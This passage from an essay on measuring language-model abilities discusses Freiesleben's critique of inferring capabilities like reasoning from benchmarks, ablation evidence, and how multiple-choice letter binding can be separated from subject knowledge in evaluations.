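Freiesleben thinks the causal account requires more than anyone can currently show about language models. Human reasoning plausibly has a basis in biological and cognitive mechanisms, but it is less clear what it would mean for a model to reason, beyond behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning. Inferring from behaviour that a construct exists takes especially strong evidence, which he thinks the realist must provide.

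In his view, research on the inside of models hasn't established robust links between internal structures and the range of behaviour that goes with a complex capability. The mechanisms found so far mostly explain narrow behaviours, and his examples involve Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge and addition. He accepts that such cases give realism partial support. The John-and-Mary circuit fits his description. It is among the most closely studied circuits in any language model, but it explains only how one small model picks a name.

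Freiesleben also considers two ways the realist might retreat. The first is to say that if reasoning doesn't exist in models as a causal structure, then no benchmark measures it, and we should stop applying the word to models. He finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. The second is to identify the capability with the behaviour itself, but this gives up the causal claim and leaves only a pattern of statistical relations. For example, a model's behaviour on tests about other people's beliefs may correlate with its behaviour on reasoning tests, but neither causes the other.

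Freiesleben would rather start from a nomological network, a web of expected relations among constructs and tests. Cronbach and Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from its place in such a network. For reasoning, Freiesleben borrows the network from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad abilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would first settle on the network, then build a benchmark for each task, combine the task scores into a weighted reasoning score, and check its correlations across many models. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores but be unrelated to emotional-intelligence scores.

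If the correlations between test scores don't match the theory's predictions, either the tests or the theory of how the abilities are related must be wrong, and the data alone can't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He mentions studies suggesting that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which would be a conflict of this kind. The human theory may also need changing for models, since reasoning may relate differently to their other abilities.

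Borsboom and colleagues had already objected to this approach, arguing that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that if causal structures exist, they will produce systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. If no such structures exist, the agreement still partly justifies using human psychological terms.

The first part of this reply is a little too strong, because causes can cancel out, as in Pearl's example of the contraceptive pill. The second part leaves a practical problem, because without a common cause behind the correlations, we have less reason to expect them to hold when the training method changes or a developer trains heavily on one of the tests.

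However, the two accounts can work together, as Freiesleben acknowledges. A nomological network predicts which scores should fall together, and which should stay the same, if a researcher damages the parts of a model that reasoning depends on. Ablation could test that prediction within a single model, which correlations across models can't do.

### Can an ability be real if no part is necessary for it?

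A realist might answer that researchers began with narrow behaviours because they are easier to study, and that they will move on to broader ones. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) already applies head ablation to everyday reasoning. It zeroes either the heads most sensitive to a problem's content or those most sensitive to its abstract form, gradually increasing the number to half of all heads, and compares the results with those from zeroing random sets of heads.

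*Thought Anchors* (2025) shows how loosely a broad ability may depend on particular parts of a network. It tested a model with 1,920 attention heads on MATH, a set of mathematics problems that the model solves by writing out its reasoning. It targeted "receiver heads", which concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences of that reasoning. The intact model solved 64% of the problems. Ablating 128 heads made no significant difference, whether or not they were receiver heads. Ablating 512 receiver heads reduced accuracy to 28%, while ablating 512 other heads reduced it to 37%. So ablating any 512 heads would probably have caused 27 of the 36 points of loss. The remaining nine points are evidence that receiver heads matter somewhat more than others, but this falls far short of the robust mapping that Freiesleben asks for.

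A better reply for the realist is that an ability doesn't need its own dedicated part. Philosophers of mind call this multiple realisation. A human and an octopus might both feel pain although their nervous systems are very different, so pain can't be identical with one kind of nerve cell. Similarly, two models could add numbers using different circuits, and a single model could contain several circuits that can each add.

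Suppose a model has three independent routes for adding numbers. Each gets 80% of sums right, and the model answers correctly whenever at least one route does. The intact model scores 99.2%. It scores 96% with one route removed, 80% with two removed, and 0% with all three removed. Because no single route is necessary (a case of overdetermination), a researcher who removed them one at a time might report that the model has no mechanism for addition. Yet changing the number of working routes changes the score, as the causal account requires.

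This reply works against anyone who treats a small drop as proof that no real ability exists. But a realist could also use it to defend almost any claim, because every score comes from some collection of parts, and the realist could call the whole collection "the capability". So the realist has to say in advance what makes several routes count as routes to the same ability. For addition, each might have to compute the digit carried to the next column. Removing them all should then lower scores on every test that involves carrying, whether the model answers in numerals, words or letters, and should not affect tests that don't. This is feasible for addition, but for reasoning there is no agreed list of what the routes would have to compute or which scores should fall, and drawing one up would mean building much of Freiesleben's network. His objection therefore stands for now as a description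 of the evidence, but it doesn't prove that models have no such abilities.

Abilities that return after brief retraining raise the same issue, because the parts that carry an ability can change over time. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations. They then removed the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. In DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms and is at most 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back at 0.915, and other neurons, many of them in earlier layers, now represented place names. The original neurons had therefore been necessary to the model before retraining, but not to every later version of it. The model may have learned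 the task again, since the retraining data taught the same task and the original training had taken only three passes. Retraining on text that doesn't teach the task would better test whether the ability had survived in hidden form. The choice of neurons was also less convincing in DistilGPT2, where removing random neurons halved the score and removing the place-name neurons lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385.

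### Losing the letter but keeping the answer

MMLU is a widely used multiple-choice benchmark with questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting. Each question has four options, and the model has to give the letter of the right one.

Lieberum and colleagues scored three Chinchilla models on MMLU by the answer letter each model ranked highest and, separately, by the answer text it ranked highest. Guessing gives 25%.

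| Parameters | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle model shows no apparent knowledge when scored on the letter of its answer, but shows a little when scored on the text. Lieberum and colleagues also made up questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word. Only the largest model did better than chance on these. The two smaller models spread their probability evenly over the four letters, so they could follow the answer format but couldn't pick the correct letter.

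Some of the 45 components they identified in the largest model are what they call correct-letter heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads guide them by bringing information from the text of the right option to the end of the prompt. The model used largely the same components on the made-up questions, which suggests that they handle letters whatever the subject. The correct-letter heads also depend on the format. When numbers replaced the letters, these heads seemed to contribute nothing, and the model did poorly.

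Removing these heads could therefore push the MMLU score towards 25% without removing the model's knowledge of biology and accounting. Lieberum and colleagues didn't test this, and backup heads might reduce the drop. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) found in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* that removing ten answer-letter heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered the right letter's probability on multiple-choice questions from about 0.77 to 0.65. Removing random heads from the same layers barely changed it.

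Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, call the matching of answers to letters "symbol binding" and built a task that tests little else. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours. Without the list, every model they tested wrote the right colour every time. Some of them failed when they had to give a letter, so the format must have caused the failure. OLMo 7B learned symbol binding between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when its accuracy on the task rose from near chance to nearly 100%. It still did badly on harder benchmarks at that stage. Someone who followed only a multiple-choice score during training could mistake learning symbol binding for a sudden gain in knowledge.

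The two steps also seem to happen at different points in the prompt. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes to decode the winning option from the activity of two models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. They then shuffled the letters while leaving the answer texts in order. Just after the last option, the probes could decode the position of the right text from the middle layers, but not its new letter. Close to the point where the model answers, they could decode the letter but no longer the position.

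Wong and colleagues swapped activity along the probes' directions, and the answer changed substantially only when they did this near the end of the prompt. Their causal evidence is therefore stronger for the letter stage than for the earlier choice of content. They leave open whether interventions on attention heads can separate the two stages.

The symbols that label answer options can also change a model's score on questions about images without changing its knowledge of the images. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) compared different sets of these symbols. Across the sets, accuracy correlated at about 0.93 with how decisively a group of copying heads attended to the symbols. This evidence is correlational and doesn't come from an ablation.

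### Tests that would separate the two

If ablating some heads lowers a multiple-choice score, a researcher can test the ablated network in other formats and on the colour task. The table shows what to expect in clear cases.

| Test after the ablation | Only symbol binding lost | Only subject knowledge lost | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question, answer by letter | falls | falls | falls |
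| Same question, scored by answer text | little change | falls | falls |
| Same question without options, free answer | little change | falls | falls |
| Colour task, answer by letter | falls | little change | falls |
| Colour task, write the word | little change | little change | falls |

The first row alone can't distinguish the three explanations, but researchers often report only that row. The last row matters because a copying head may help the model write words as well as letters. If the model can no longer write "yellow" after reading it in the prompt, a wrong free answer about biology is weak evidence that it has lost its knowledge of biology.

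Free answers also guard against the opposite error, where the intact score overstates the ability. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It reached 39% on MMLU and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where ten options make chance 10%. An ablation could lower a multiple-choice score by removing the ability to spot patterns in the options, without affecting knowledge or symbol binding. Other models don't necessarily use these patterns when they can see the question, but the score alone can't rule out that they do.

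Chandak and colleagues propose letting the model answer freely and having a second model check the answer against a reference. On difficult mathematics problems, they measured how well this method and multiple choice each agreed with a rule-based check of free answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Free answers checked by a model with only 1.7 billion parameters scored 0.97, and multiple choice scored 0.26. Changing the format also changed how several models ranked. Stronger models still show a gap between the two formats. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored an average of 11 points higher on multiple choice than on free answers, and GPT-4o mini scored 21 points higher.

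### One damaged model and many different ones

Even if an ablation passed all these tests, it would compare a model only with a damaged copy of itself, whereas the causal account concerns differences between those who take the test. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, warn that a causal claim based on differences between people doesn't automatically apply within one person. Nor does a cause found within one person automatically explain differences between people. Cutting off any student's oxygen would lower their exam score, but oxygen doesn't explain why one student does better than another. Likewise, removing heads from the largest Chinchilla model might show that it needs them without explaining why it beats the 7-billion-parameter model. The gap between those two models is 42 points by letter and 33 by text, so symbol binding may account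 for some of it and knowledge for most of the rest. Researchers could test this by teaching the smaller model to match answers to letters, using questions that need no knowledge, and measuring how much of the gap closes.
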